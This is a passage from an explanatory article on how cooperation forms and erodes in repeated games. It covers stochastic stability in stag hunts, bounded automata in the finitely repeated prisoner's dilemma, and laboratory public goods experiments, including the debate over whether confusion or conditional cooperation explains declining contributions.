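Going back to stag is much harder. In a group that hunts hare, a player gains by switching to stag only if at least fifteen others already hunt it, so fifteen players would have to make the same mistake at about the same time. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives general formulas for the number of mistakes needed in each direction, which yield 5 and 15 here.

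There are 15,504 ways to choose five players out of twenty, and as many ways to choose fifteen. If each player errs with a small probability ε in each round, the chances of the two changes are therefore about 15,504ε⁵ and 15,504ε¹⁵. The first is about 1/ε¹⁰ times the second, a ratio that grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

| Chance that a player errs in a round | Chance of at least 5 errors among 20 | Chance of at least 15 errors among 20 |
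|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 23 | 1 in 100 billion |
| 5% | 1 in 390 | 1 in 2.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 1% | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 6.8 × 10²⁵ |

A state is stochastically stable if the share of time a group spends in it over the very long run stays above zero as the error rate approaches zero. Of hunting hare and hunting stag, only hunting hare is stochastically stable. Weidenholzer shows that in any game of this kind, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the only stochastically stable one if the group is large enough and everyone meets everyone and replies to current play.

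Like neutral drift, the mistakes only make a collapse possible, and the drift away from cooperation is the collapse that follows. Each player who switches to hare earns more by doing so but lowers the average payoff of every remaining stag hunter by 4/19, or 0.21 points. Everyone ends up with 3 points instead of 4.

### The minimum-effort experiments

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) tested people in a larger version of the stag hunt. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds. In each round a player received, in dollars,

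0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

If everyone chose effort level 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned $0.70. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a player who alone goes one step higher wastes 10 cents, and one who alone goes one step lower saves 10 cents but loses 20. The players could not talk, and after each round they learned the group's lowest effort.

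In the first round, 31% of players chose the highest effort and 2% chose the lowest. Within ten rounds, 72% had reached the lowest (Crawford, 1991, *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*).

| Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Large group, effort costs 10 cents a step | 72% at the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| Large group, effort free | 96% at the highest effort by round 5 |
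| Large group, cost restored | 84% at the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Pairs with a fixed partner | 90% at the highest effort within 7 rounds |
| Pairs with a new partner each round | No clear trend |

Group size matters because a single low choice sets everyone's payoff. An extra step of effort costs 10 cents and returns 20 only if all the others go at least as high, so a player should take the step only if they are more likely than not to do so. A single partner has to be at least 50% likely to go that high, while each of fourteen others choosing independently has to be about 95% likely.

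Counting mistakes leads to a similar conclusion. In a group of fifteen at the highest effort, one person who drops to 1 can lead the other fourteen to lower their effort too, but once everyone is at 1, fourteen people would have to raise their effort together to give the last one a reason to follow. In a pair, one mistake is enough in either direction, so mistakes favour neither equilibrium. This fits the lack of a trend among players who kept changing partners. Fixed pairs did better. Crawford suggests that they, unlike players in the other conditions, chose partly to influence what their partner would do later.

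Most of these groups did not start near full cooperation, so their fall is only partly an example of drift. The groups that had just played with free effort are a better example, because nearly everyone in them had been choosing 7 shortly before the cost returned. But they had already seen effort collapse under the same payoffs, and may have expected it to happen again.

The experiments also differ from the theory in that the mistakes die out. In his later paper, Crawford fitted a model in which players move their effort towards the last announced result, with a random element because they are unsure about each other. If efforts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one step, the lowest of fifteen is on average about 1.7 steps below the mean, and the lowest of two about 0.6. Players in a large group therefore keep lowering their effort towards a disappointing minimum. Crawford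 estimated that this uncertainty disappeared as people learned to predict each other, so each group stayed at the equilibrium it had reached.

When payoffs depended on the median effort instead of the minimum, one low choice did not do the same damage. Those groups of nine settled on whatever median they had started with. In the 1993 models, by contrast, mistakes never stop, so the starting point eventually ceases to matter.

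### Waiting times in large groups

The shift to the safer equilibrium may take too long to matter. With an error rate of 10%, enough players in a group of 20 err at once to end stag hunting about once every 23 rounds. In a group of 200, ending it takes 50 simultaneous errors, which happen about once in a billion rounds, so stag hunting there is metastable and, for practical purposes, permanent.

Mailath and colleagues recognised this problem and illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard, an example Weidenholzer repeats. Many people consider its layout inefficient, but it has so many users that individuals switching independently would not replace it within any reasonable time.

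*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) showed that the effect of rare mistakes depends on who plays with whom. Suppose the players stand in a circle, each playing only with their two neighbours, and one switches from stag to hare by mistake. A neighbour who reconsiders now has one stag partner and one hare partner, expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and switches. Neither of these two hare hunters wants to switch back, because each now has a neighbour who hunts hare. The stag hunters next to them then switch for the same reason, one after another, until everyone hunts hare.

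To undo this, mistakes must leave no two hare hunters side by side, which takes at least every second player.

| | Errors that can end stag hunting | Errors needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 players, everyone meets everyone | 5 | 15 |
| 20 players in a circle | 1 | 10 |
| 200 players, everyone meets everyone | 50 | 150 |
| 200 players in a circle | 1 | 100 |

The expected wait for a mistake that can start the collapse no longer grows with group size. Weidenholzer reports a similar result for players on a grid with four neighbours each, though there the patch of hare hunters needs further mistakes to grow. Ellison concluded that history largely determines play in large groups whose members meet at random, while the risk-dominant equilibrium can prevail when people deal with a few neighbours. So a large group that mixes freely can keep a cooperative equilibrium that a chain of neighbours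 would soon lose.

### Mistakes that are not random

The counts above are based on mistakes being equally likely in both equilibria. But hare hunters earn less, and dissatisfied people may experiment more. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players, in which 40 errors lead to the safer equilibrium and 60 lead back. If players err with probability ε² in the better equilibrium and ε in the safer one, those 40 errors are about as unlikely as 80 errors with probability ε. That is more than the 60 needed to return, so the better equilibrium is stochastically stable.

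Stag hunting is harder to sustain in the group of twenty because the gap between 5 and 15 is wider. If hare hunters erred in one round in ten, stag hunters would have to err in fewer than about one round in a thousand for stag hunting to outlast hare hunting. Some kinds of non-random error favour hare hunting even more. Under the logit choice rule, players make a mistake less often when it loses them more points. A player who deviates from the others loses 1 point if they hunt stag but 3 if they hunt hare, so mistakes are more common when the group is hunting stag.

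Adding an option that no sensible player would choose can also reverse the prediction. Suppose a player might, by mistake, do something that harms everyone, hare hunters far more than stag hunters. If the difference is large enough, one such mistake makes stag the best reply for all the others, and the group can then settle on stag. The long-run result so depends on which mistakes are possible as well as on the payoffs of the two main actions. Weidenholzer notes that in a large enough circle, neither this change nor the earlier one reverses the prediction, because a small patch of hare hunters can still spread.

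### Choosing partners and talking

Players may do much better if they can move away from those who hunt hare. In one model that Weidenholzer describes, a player who reconsiders chooses both an action and one of two islands. If all twenty players are hunting hare on one island and a single player moves to the empty one to hunt stag, the others can earn 4 by following. Returning the group to hare hunting takes five errors, so stag hunting is now the stochastically stable outcome.

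This escape is only partial if the islands have limited space, because some players stay behind and keep hunting hare while the others hunt stag on the other island. With the payoffs used here and a large enough population, even this partial escape requires each island to have room for more than three quarters of all the players. With less room, players on both islands end up hunting hare.

Players could also promise each other to hunt stag, but a promise is weak evidence if the speaker would want it believed whatever they planned to do. Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about stag hunts in which a hare hunter benefits when the other player hunts stag. With the payoffs used here, a hare hunter earns 3 whatever the other player does and so gains nothing by lying, which makes a promise to hunt stag easier to believe.

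A message can be more convincing when players pay money to send it. In a later experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median-effort game. Without an auction, all six groups had settled on inefficient equilibria. With the auction, all eight groups bid the price up to a level that they could recover only at the highest effort, and then reached that effort within three to five rounds. Crawford compares the bids to communication before play, since someone who pays that much for a place presumably intends to choose a high effort. A few low choices needn't lower the median, though, so an auction might do less for a large group whose payoffs depend on its least cooperative member.

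## Which limits on rationality protect cooperation and which erode it

So far, agents with little foresight or a poor model of their partners have mostly lost cooperation that better reasoners could have kept. The opposite happens in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where perfect reasoners defect in every round and several kinds of limited player cooperate.

### Backward induction

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. The argument for defecting in all ten rounds, called backward induction, starts from the end and has four premises:

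1. Both players know that round ten is the last.
2. Each wants as many points as possible. Nothing follows round ten, so both defect in it.
3. Each knows that the other wants as many points as possible. Each therefore expects defection in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so cooperating in round nine gains nothing later, and both defect there too.
4. Each knows that the other knows this, and so on, with a further layer of knowledge for each earlier round.

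The players end up with 10 points each, when they could have had 30.

The fourth premise is the strongest. Robert Aumann proved that if players have all these layers of knowledge, they will follow backward induction in games of this kind. Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, point out that the argument is no firm guide for a player once the other player departs from it. If a partner cooperates in round one, at least one premise must be false, and the player may benefit from cooperating for a while.

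A second argument does not require layers of knowledge. If a pair of strategies leads to any cooperation, there is a last round in which someone cooperates. That player would gain by defecting in that round and lose nothing afterwards, since the partner defects in every later round. The pair is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, so in every equilibrium both players always defect. But this argument assumes that the player can carry out the improved strategy. The ten-round game has about 10³⁰⁸ strategies, and a player with limited memory can use only some of them.

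### Machines that cannot count to ten

Suppose the partner uses grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round. The table shows what a player earns by cooperating up to some round and defecting from then on, and how many states a finite automaton needs to play this way.

| First defection | Total points | States needed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 30 | 1 |
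| Round 10 | 32 | 10 |
| Round 9 | 30 | 9 |
| Round 8 | 28 | 8 |
| Round 1 | 14 | 1 |

Against a grim trigger partner, a machine can beat steady cooperation only by defecting in round ten. This takes ten states, because the partner makes the same move in every earlier round and the machine has to count the rounds itself. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would loop and never defect. So if both players are limited to nine states, neither can gain by deviating from grim trigger, and they can sustain a cooperative equilibrium that players without this limit could not.

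The permanent punishment matters here. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, gives a similar result for tit-for-tat when machines have at least two states but fewer states than there are rounds. That result holds if exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points. If it earns 5, a five-state machine that defects in every fifth round scores 31 against tit-for-tat. It loses only 1 point overall by defecting in round five, because tit-for-tat forgives it, and gains 2 by defecting in round ten.

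Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) extended the idea to much larger machines. His *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the theorem for a game of T rounds and any whole number k. If T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives the players within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation.

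Many of these machines have more than enough states to count the rounds, so another task must use up the states to prevent them from counting. In a proof by Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis, each player opens with a long sequence of moves. The other player has to store the sequence and show at intervals that it still remembers it, and any failure triggers permanent defection. Only a machine whose size grows exponentially with the number of rounds has enough states to do this and also count the rounds. Neyman shows that if all players have machines that large, the ordinary equilibria return, and both defect throughout.

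*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* criticises such results because they produce cooperation by using up the machine's capacity, with patterns of play that would collapse if moves sometimes went wrong. This is a strong objection to the business cards. It also applies to two grim trigger players, because a single slip ends their cooperation. Over ten rounds with a 1% chance of error per move, though, they would still finish without a slip about 82% of the time.

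### When memory has a price

A preference for using less memory can have the opposite effect from a cap on memory. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), the game never ends and machines can be any size, but players use fewer states whenever they can do so without lowering their average payoff. Two grim trigger players never use the state in which they punish, so each has a reason to drop it. Rubinstein proved that steady mutual cooperation cannot be a solution. With payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting and −1 for being exploited, the players either always defect or take turns exploiting each other. Equal turns give each player an average of 1 point per round, half of what mutual cooperation would bring.

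Turn-taking survives because the players regularly use the states that let them threaten punishment. TAT-FOR-TIT, a machine from the evolutionary models, defects once at the start to keep its punishing state in use. It fails in Rubinstein's model because players may change machines after any round, and after the first round the punishing state is useless to its owner.

In the ten-round game, a penalty on each state can remove both the temptation to defect in the last round and the threat of punishment. If the penalty is 0.3 points per state, a grim trigger player who wants to defect in round ten needs eight extra states, and so loses 2.4 points to gain only 2. But dropping the punishing state saves 0.3 points and loses nothing against a cooperator. Once one player has dropped it, the other can earn 50 points by defecting throughout. *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information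 processing costs*, by Ho, reports simulations that fit this account. Populations of evolving automata learned to cooperate in a game of fixed length, even from a hostile start, but cooperation broke down when larger automata incurred a penalty.

### Small gains and slight doubts

The economist Roy Radner explained cooperation by a different limit, indifference to small gains. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than some small amount by switching strategy. When both players use grim trigger for ten rounds, the most either can gain by switching is 2 points, or 0.2 a round, so players who ignore gains that small will cooperate to the end. Over a hundred rounds, the same 2 points are only 0.02 a round. But the players must judge the gain against the whole game. In the last round, a player who considers only that round can get 5 points by defecting instead of 3 by cooperating.

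Uncertainty about the partner can also protect cooperation. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson, in *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), kept the players fully rational but limited what they knew about each other. If a player's partner might be someone who cooperates until the player defects and then retaliates, even a selfish partner has a reason to act that way. Defecting early earns the selfish partner 5 once but reveals the selfishness, while cooperating earns 3 a round for many rounds. Selfish players defect near the end, when few rounds remain in which to earn 3.

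A simplified version shows that even a small chance of meeting a cooperative partner can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Over ten rounds, grim trigger earns 30 against a grim-trigger partner and 9 against one who always defects, while always defecting earns 14 and 10. Grim trigger therefore does better than always defecting if the chance that the partner plays grim trigger is above 1 in 17, or about 6%. In a four-round game the chance has to exceed 20%, and in a two-round game grim trigger never does better.

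### How experience makes cooperation unravel

People usually begin these games by cooperating. Suppose two players both intend to cooperate for all ten rounds, and each learns what the other tends to do. Either player can then gain 2 points by defecting in round ten. Once both do that, either can gain 2 points by also defecting in round nine, and so on back to round one. But each time both players take such a step, each ends up with 2 points fewer than before, so after ten steps their totals have fallen from 30 points each to 10. This unravelling meets all four conditions for drift.

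Early experiments disagreed about whether players learn to defect earlier. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that final defection moved to earlier rounds as players gained experience, while James Andreoni and John Miller reported in 1993 that first defections came later. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed five experiments with 340 participants and added a new one at New York University. Students there played 20 or 30 games, each with a new partner. The games had four or eight rounds and either easy or difficult payoffs. Difficult payoffs gave players more for exploiting a cooperator and less for being exploited than easy ones did.

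Embrey and colleagues found two kinds of learning with opposite effects on cooperation. People gradually settle on a threshold strategy, cooperating until a chosen round as long as the partner does, and then defecting. Before they settle, many defect early or switch back and forth, so learning the strategy delays the first defection. But the best reply to a partner who defects from round m is to defect from round m − 1, so the thresholds gradually move earlier. In the easy eight-round games, cooperation in round one rose to nearly 90%. Excluding first-round defections, however, the most common round for the first defection moved one round earlier for every ten games played.

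The experiment also suggests that longer games encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, rather than, as is commonly believed, because people cannot reason back through so many rounds. By the calculation used above for grim trigger, a player needs to be about 40% sure of a reciprocating partner for cooperation to be worthwhile in both the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game. If the number of reasoning steps mattered by itself, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation in round one, but the rates were about the same, mostly between 40% and 60%.

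Thirty games were too few to show where the unravelling ends, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated longer play. In the easy eight-round game, over 80% of the simulated students still cooperated in round one after 1,000 games, though the rate was slowly falling. In the other three versions, the rate soon fell below 10%. When the researchers gave the simulated students from the easy eight-round game the difficult payoffs, their cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games. The speed of the decline is therefore explained by the payoffs rather than by differences in how the students learned.

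### A minority that stops the decline

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) followed real players for much longer. They recruited 113 people online to play twenty ten-round games a day on twenty weekdays, and 94 finished. Partners were anonymous and changed after every game. The payoffs were 5 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection, 7 for exploiting and 1 for being exploited.

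First defections came earlier in the game each day for about a week, then their timing stopped changing. Of the 94 players, 58 behaved much as the unravelling argument predicts, and the round from which they would defect gradually moved earlier, to round ten, nine, eight or seven. In at least 80% of their games, the other 36 cooperated until their partner defected, and they earned clearly less than the rest from the second day on. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84%.

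This minority of steady cooperators limits how early it is worthwhile for selfish players to defect. With these payoffs, suppose 40% of players are steady cooperators and all the selfish ones defect from round seven. A selfish player who starts defecting in round six instead gains 0.4 points on average, but one who waits until round ten gains 1.2, because the extra rounds with steady cooperators are worth more than the occasional loss to a selfish partner.

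Mao and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Without steady cooperators, selfish learners ended up defecting from round one. With 40% steady cooperators, round nine became the most common threshold, and cooperation held for at least 4,000 games. The critical share was about 10%, which matches a short calculation. If every other selfish player defects from the start, a selfish player who cooperates until round ten gains 18 points with a steady cooperator and loses 2 with anyone else, so cooperating raises the player's average score when steady cooperators exceed 10%.

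Embrey and colleagues found only a limited effect when they removed the most cooperative students from their simulations. Mao's game was longer and had mild payoffs, and its players could guess that they would meet the same people again, all of which favour cooperation. It is also unclear whether the steady cooperators were less rational than the rest. In a survey, some of them mentioned fairness or the other player's welfare, some thought cooperation served their own interests in such a long experiment, and others gave no reason.

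Even selfish populations do not always stay at full defection. Lindgren and Verendel simulated evolution in games of fixed length. Full defection was stable when mutations were rare and only threshold strategies were available. They then added "convincers", which cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the partner does, and "followers", which defect first but return a partner's cooperation. Like suspicious tit-for-tat, followers can spread among defectors by neutral drift, and convincers can then profit from them. For a wide range of payoffs, the population cycled instead of settling, although backward induction still ruled out any cooperative equilibrium.

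### Seeing one's own payoffs too clearly

*Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation* (Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea, 2017) tested how better information about one's own payoffs affects cooperation, using 18 pairs of players in each of two conditions. Partners stayed together for 600 periods of eight seconds and chose numbers from 0.1 to 6, with higher numbers meaning fiercer competition. Each player earned 0.5 euro cents per period if both chose 6, 2 cents if both chose 3 (the Nash equilibrium of a single period), and 3.45 cents if both chose 0.1.

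No player knew the payoff formula. After each period, all players saw both choices and both payoffs. In one condition, they also saw a curve showing what they could have earned with any other choice, given their partner's choice in that period.

| Periods | Average choice with the curve | Average choice without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | 3.37 | 3.65 |
| 26–300 | 2.93 | 2.22 |
| 301–600 | 2.62 | 1.23 |

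The players without the curve competed harder at first but cooperated far more in the end. In the last 300 periods, their median earnings were €9.56, compared with €6.01 for players who had it.

Huck and colleagues attributed the difference to the rules of thumb people used. Without the curve, people first copied a partner who had chosen a higher number and earned more. This lowered profits so much that they stopped. They then matched their partner's choices and kept moving in the same direction as long as their own profit rose. If both players lower their numbers together, both profits rise, so both continue. With the curve, people moved towards the choice that would have been best against their partner's last one. This rule did tolerably well, so they had less reason to abandon it.

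The curve in effect made people independent learners. Neither group started near cooperation, so the experiment is evidence about how information keeps people from reaching cooperation, not about how they drift away from it.

### Selection for sharper choice

Evolution might remove a protective limit on rationality. *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) models players who occasionally compare their current move with the alternative, holding the partner's move fixed. They switch according to the logit rule with selection strength β, the inverse of the temperature, so players with a higher β respond more sharply to payoffs.

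With payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and two equally sharp players, the model gives mutual cooperation a weight of exp(−2β), mutual defection a weight of exp(β), and each of the two mixed outcomes a weight of 1. The 2 in exp(−2β) is the greed in this game, and the implicit coefficient of 1 in exp(β) is the fear.

| β | Share of rounds with mutual defection | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.25 |
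| 1 | 56% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 91% | 1.14 |

Both players would be better off if both were less rational, but when one is more rational than the other, that player defects more often and earns more. Couto and colleagues let the players' rationality, β, evolve by giving higher earners more offspring. In most prisoner's dilemmas, β rose without limit while average payoffs fell.

The exceptions are games with little greed compared with fear. In these games, a partner is more likely to cooperate when the player does, so a player can benefit from remaining a somewhat erratic learner who sometimes cooperates. In the snowdrift game, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, a poor learner can beat a good one. In one example, the poor learner earned 0.86 and the better learner 0.52, because the poor learner was slow to cooperate and the better one cooperated instead. In stag hunts where hare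 is the safer choice, populations split into careful learners and near-random ones, and average payoffs eventually rose.

### A rule for sorting the limits

In many of these cases, a limit protects cooperation if it keeps agents from noticing or carrying out a profitable defection, and erodes cooperation if it keeps them from seeing what they will later lose by defecting.

| Limit | What the player misses | Effect |
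|---|---|---|
| Too few states to count the rounds | The gain from defecting in the last round | Protects |
| Indifference to small gains | The same gain | Protects |
| Inexperience with a known last round | The gain from defecting just before the partner | Protects until players learn |
| Outdated estimates in Q-learning | The high payoff from exploiting a cooperator | Protects, sometimes for millions of rounds |
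| Short foresight | The partner's retaliation | Erodes |
| Treating the partner as fixed | The partner's response | Erodes |

Doubt about the partner's type also protects cooperation, though it does not hide the gain from defecting. It leads a selfish player to expect a later loss from defecting. That loss may not exist, since the partner may be just as selfish and about to defect anyway. The rule should therefore also include limits that make players overestimate what they would lose by defecting.

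Rubinstein's penalty on memory is harder to fit to the rule. A player who drops an unused punishment to save memory hasn't misjudged anything, and the partner's defection then really does go unpunished. The rule covers how a limit affects the player tempted to defect, but not how it affects the other player's ability to retaliate. The rule also doesn't apply to the stag hunt, because when everyone hunts stag there is no profitable defection for a limit to hide.

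The same limit can also protect or erode cooperation, depending on how severe it is. In the ten-round game, a machine with one state cannot punish. A machine with two to nine states can punish but cannot count to the last round, and one with ten can do both. Two grim trigger players are in equilibrium only when the limit is between two and nine states, so tightening it to one or loosening it to ten can end their cooperation.

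## Why contributions fall in experiments with people

People in laboratory games also tend to start out fairly cooperative and become less so. Economists disagree about whether this happens because players learn that they earn more by cooperating less or because they lose trust in each other. Most of the evidence comes from the public goods game, which extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group.

In a common version, four players each hold 20 tokens and decide how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund pays 0.4 to every player, including the one who gave it. Giving a token therefore costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. A player's payoff is

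20 − (tokens the player gives) + 0.4 × (tokens all four give).

| | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each non-giver |
|---|---|---|
| All four give everything | 32 | – |
| Three give everything, one gives nothing | 24 | 44 |
| One gives everything, three give nothing | 8 | 28 |
| Nobody gives | – | 20 |

Withholding a token gains 0.6 whatever the others do, so greed and fear are equally strong reasons not to give.

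Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected 237 published games of this kind with 17,940 participants. On average, people gave 49% of their tokens in the first round, and the share then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. Because play starts about halfway to full cooperation, the fall only partly meets the first condition for drift.

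### Learning or disappointment

One explanation is payoff-based learning. On this view, many people are mostly self-interested but don't see at first that giving costs them money. They try different amounts, notice that they tend to earn more when they give less, and reduce their contributions, much as a Q-learner does.

The other explanation is conditional cooperation. Its supporters think that most people understand the game and are willing to give if others do. These players start out expecting others to give more than they do, and cut their own giving when they find out. For someone with these preferences, the game is closer to a stag hunt, because the best choice depends on what the others are likely to do.

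| Situation | Prediction from payoff-based learning | Prediction from conditional cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Players don't know that other people are involved | Giving still falls | No reason to fall, since there is nobody to match |
| Partners are computers | Confused people give anyway | No reason to give |
| Players see others' choices but not their own payoffs | Giving falls more slowly | Giving falls just as fast |
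| The game stops and starts again | Giving stays low | Giving may recover if people regain hope |

### What people would give if others gave

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, directly measured people's willingness to match others. They asked 140 students in Zurich to fill in a table showing how much they would give for each possible average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. The computer picked one person in each group and used their table to set their actual contribution, so the answers affected what people earned. By their tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free riders who gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another 12% gave more as others gave more, but only up to a point, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern.

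The same students also played ten ordinary rounds, in new groups each time, and stated before each round what they expected others to give. This let Fischbacher and Gächter examine which part of the process causes the decline. In their tables, students gave on average about 0.96 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token of the others' average contribution. Suppose everyone follows this rule and expects others to repeat their last contribution. If each person starts by giving 8 tokens, contributions fall to 4.4 in the next round, then 2.8, then 2.1, and level off near 1.7.

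Real contributions fell more slowly. People moved their expectations only part of the way towards what they had just seen, and they gave somewhat more than their tables implied. When Fischbacher and Gächter built both features into a simulation, its results closely matched the real averages. Simulated players who exactly matched what they expected of others gave about 8 tokens throughout. Replacing every player's table with the average one removed the free riders but hardly slowed the decline except near the end. So cooperation can collapse in a group with no selfish members if most of them want to give slightly less than others do.

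This conclusion depends on the tables reflecting what people want rather than their misunderstanding of the game. Fischbacher and Gächter started the experiment only after every participant had correctly answered ten questions about the payoffs. They took this as proof that the participants understood the game, but their critics doubt it.

### Games in a black box

*The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a way to remove all social motives. Players decide how many virtual coins to put into a "black box", knowing only that it applies a formula with a chance element and returns some coins. They are actually playing a public goods game with other people in the room. In the original experiment, players put in 40–50% of their coins at first and about 15% by the sixteenth round, much as they do in the ordinary game. These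 players could not be disappointed in anyone, so learning alone can produce a decline of the usual size.

Learning should be slower when other people's choices hide the effect of one's own. If each token pays m to every member of a group of N people, giving everything instead of nothing changes a player's payoff by 1 − m per token held. The others' choices can change it by up to m(N − 1). The player therefore controls a share of

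(1 − m) / [(1 − m) + m(N − 1)]

of the range of possible payoffs. In the standard game this is 0.6/(0.6 + 1.2), or one third. Burton-Chellew and West compared black boxes in which the share was larger or smaller. They also ran versions in which computers making random choices replaced the hidden human partners, and the players learned at about the same speed. The table gives the average number of coins, out of 20, that players put in during the final round.

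| Group size | Return per coin to each member | Share under own control | After 16 rounds, human partners | After 40 rounds, computer partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 43% | 3.0 | not tested |
| 3 | 0.8 | 11% | 10.1 | 6.2 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12% | 10.3 | 5.4 |

When players' own choices had little effect on their payoffs, they learned so slowly that they seemed to have learned nothing after 16 rounds. Their learning became clear only in the longer games. An experimenter who stopped at round 16 could have mistaken slow learning for stable cooperation, just as a tester could by watching two Q-learners too briefly.

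The 237 published games showed the same pattern. Contributions fell faster in smaller groups and where each token returned less, and the share under a player's own control predicted the speed better than those two factors did separately. Conditional cooperation does not obviously predict this, though it might if people are more patient with non-givers when giving does more good. Burton-Chellew and West tested several versions of that idea, and none fitted as well. Their data were averages from different studies, so they can't show why any particular person gave less.

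In ten other games, each token contributed returned more than 1 to its giver. Selfish and generous players should both give everything in such a game, but people initially gave 66% of their tokens. Confusion easily explains why they held some back, and spite might also explain it, but kindness does not.

### Hiding payoffs and playing with computers

A black box differs from the ordinary game in many ways, so people may think differently about it. In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) therefore kept the standard rules and changed only the feedback. Their 616 participants in Lausanne played nine rounds in fixed groups of four.

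| Feedback after each round | Groups | Fall in giving per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1.0 |
| Others' choices | 53 | 1.9 |
| Own payoff | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 |

Giving fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their own payoffs, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only others' choices. Showing people their payoffs as well as others' choices made giving fall faster. It should have changed nothing, because anyone who understands the game can work out their payoff from the others' choices. Huck and colleagues similarly found that people who saw more about their own payoffs cooperated less in the long run.

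The evidence that seeing others' choices does not matter is weaker. Giving fell almost twice as fast in groups that saw this information as in groups that received no feedback. The difference was not statistically significant, partly because so few groups received no feedback. Its confidence interval runs from a decline about half a point per round slower to one 2.2 points per round faster, so a sizeable effect remains possible.

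Before the main game, every participant also played one round with three computers that contributed at random. Giving could not help or influence anybody, yet 82% of people gave something, and the average was 41% of their tokens. Afterwards, Burton-Chellew and Guérin asked whether a player trying to earn the most in a single round should consider the others' contributions. Only 25% correctly answered no. Asked about their motives, 54% of those who answered chose making as much money as possible for themselves, and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

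### The dispute over confusion

If confusion causes people to give, explaining the game better should make them give less. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, told some participants which strategies maximise their own income and which maximise the group's. This had no significant effect on participants' contribution tables, expectations or contributions in a repeated game. It is the most direct evidence against the learning explanation, although people may learn less from a sentence in the instructions than from experiencing a loss.

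Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, required participants to pass a quiz before continuing, and found that 2.5% in one study and 4% in another misunderstood the game. They suggest that people who give to computers may be following social norms. Behaviour in the black box is harder to explain this way, because its players see nothing that resembles a social situation.

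Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the participants in the second study had failed another question, which asked whether the best amount to give depends on what others give. The 4% comes from a question that states what the others have given and asks for the best amount to give in response. A person could answer it correctly and still wrongly believe that giving in a round will lead others to give in the same round. Estimates of confusion among the same people therefore range from 4% to 74%, depending on which question is used to measure it.

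Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that the experiment had no comparison group with the usual, lighter instructions, so it cannot show that the quiz removed confusion. In their *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues answered that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. That is sensible advice for new experiments, but it doesn't settle whether confusion explained cooperation in earlier ones.

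### Conditional cooperators who stop being conditional

The two sides also disagree about what changes during a game. Fischbacher and Gächter argue that people's willingness to match others stays the same and only their expectations fall. As evidence, they report that the tables looked alike whether people filled them in before the ten rounds, as in half the sessions, or afterwards, as in the other half.

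In *The stability of conditional cooperation*, Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020) instead asked participants for the tables in every round. They paired 134 people in Trento, with a new partner each time. Each person could send 0, 50 or 100 tokens, and the partner received three times that amount. Participants stated how much they would send if they moved first, how much they would send in response to each possible amount if they moved second, and what they expected others to do.

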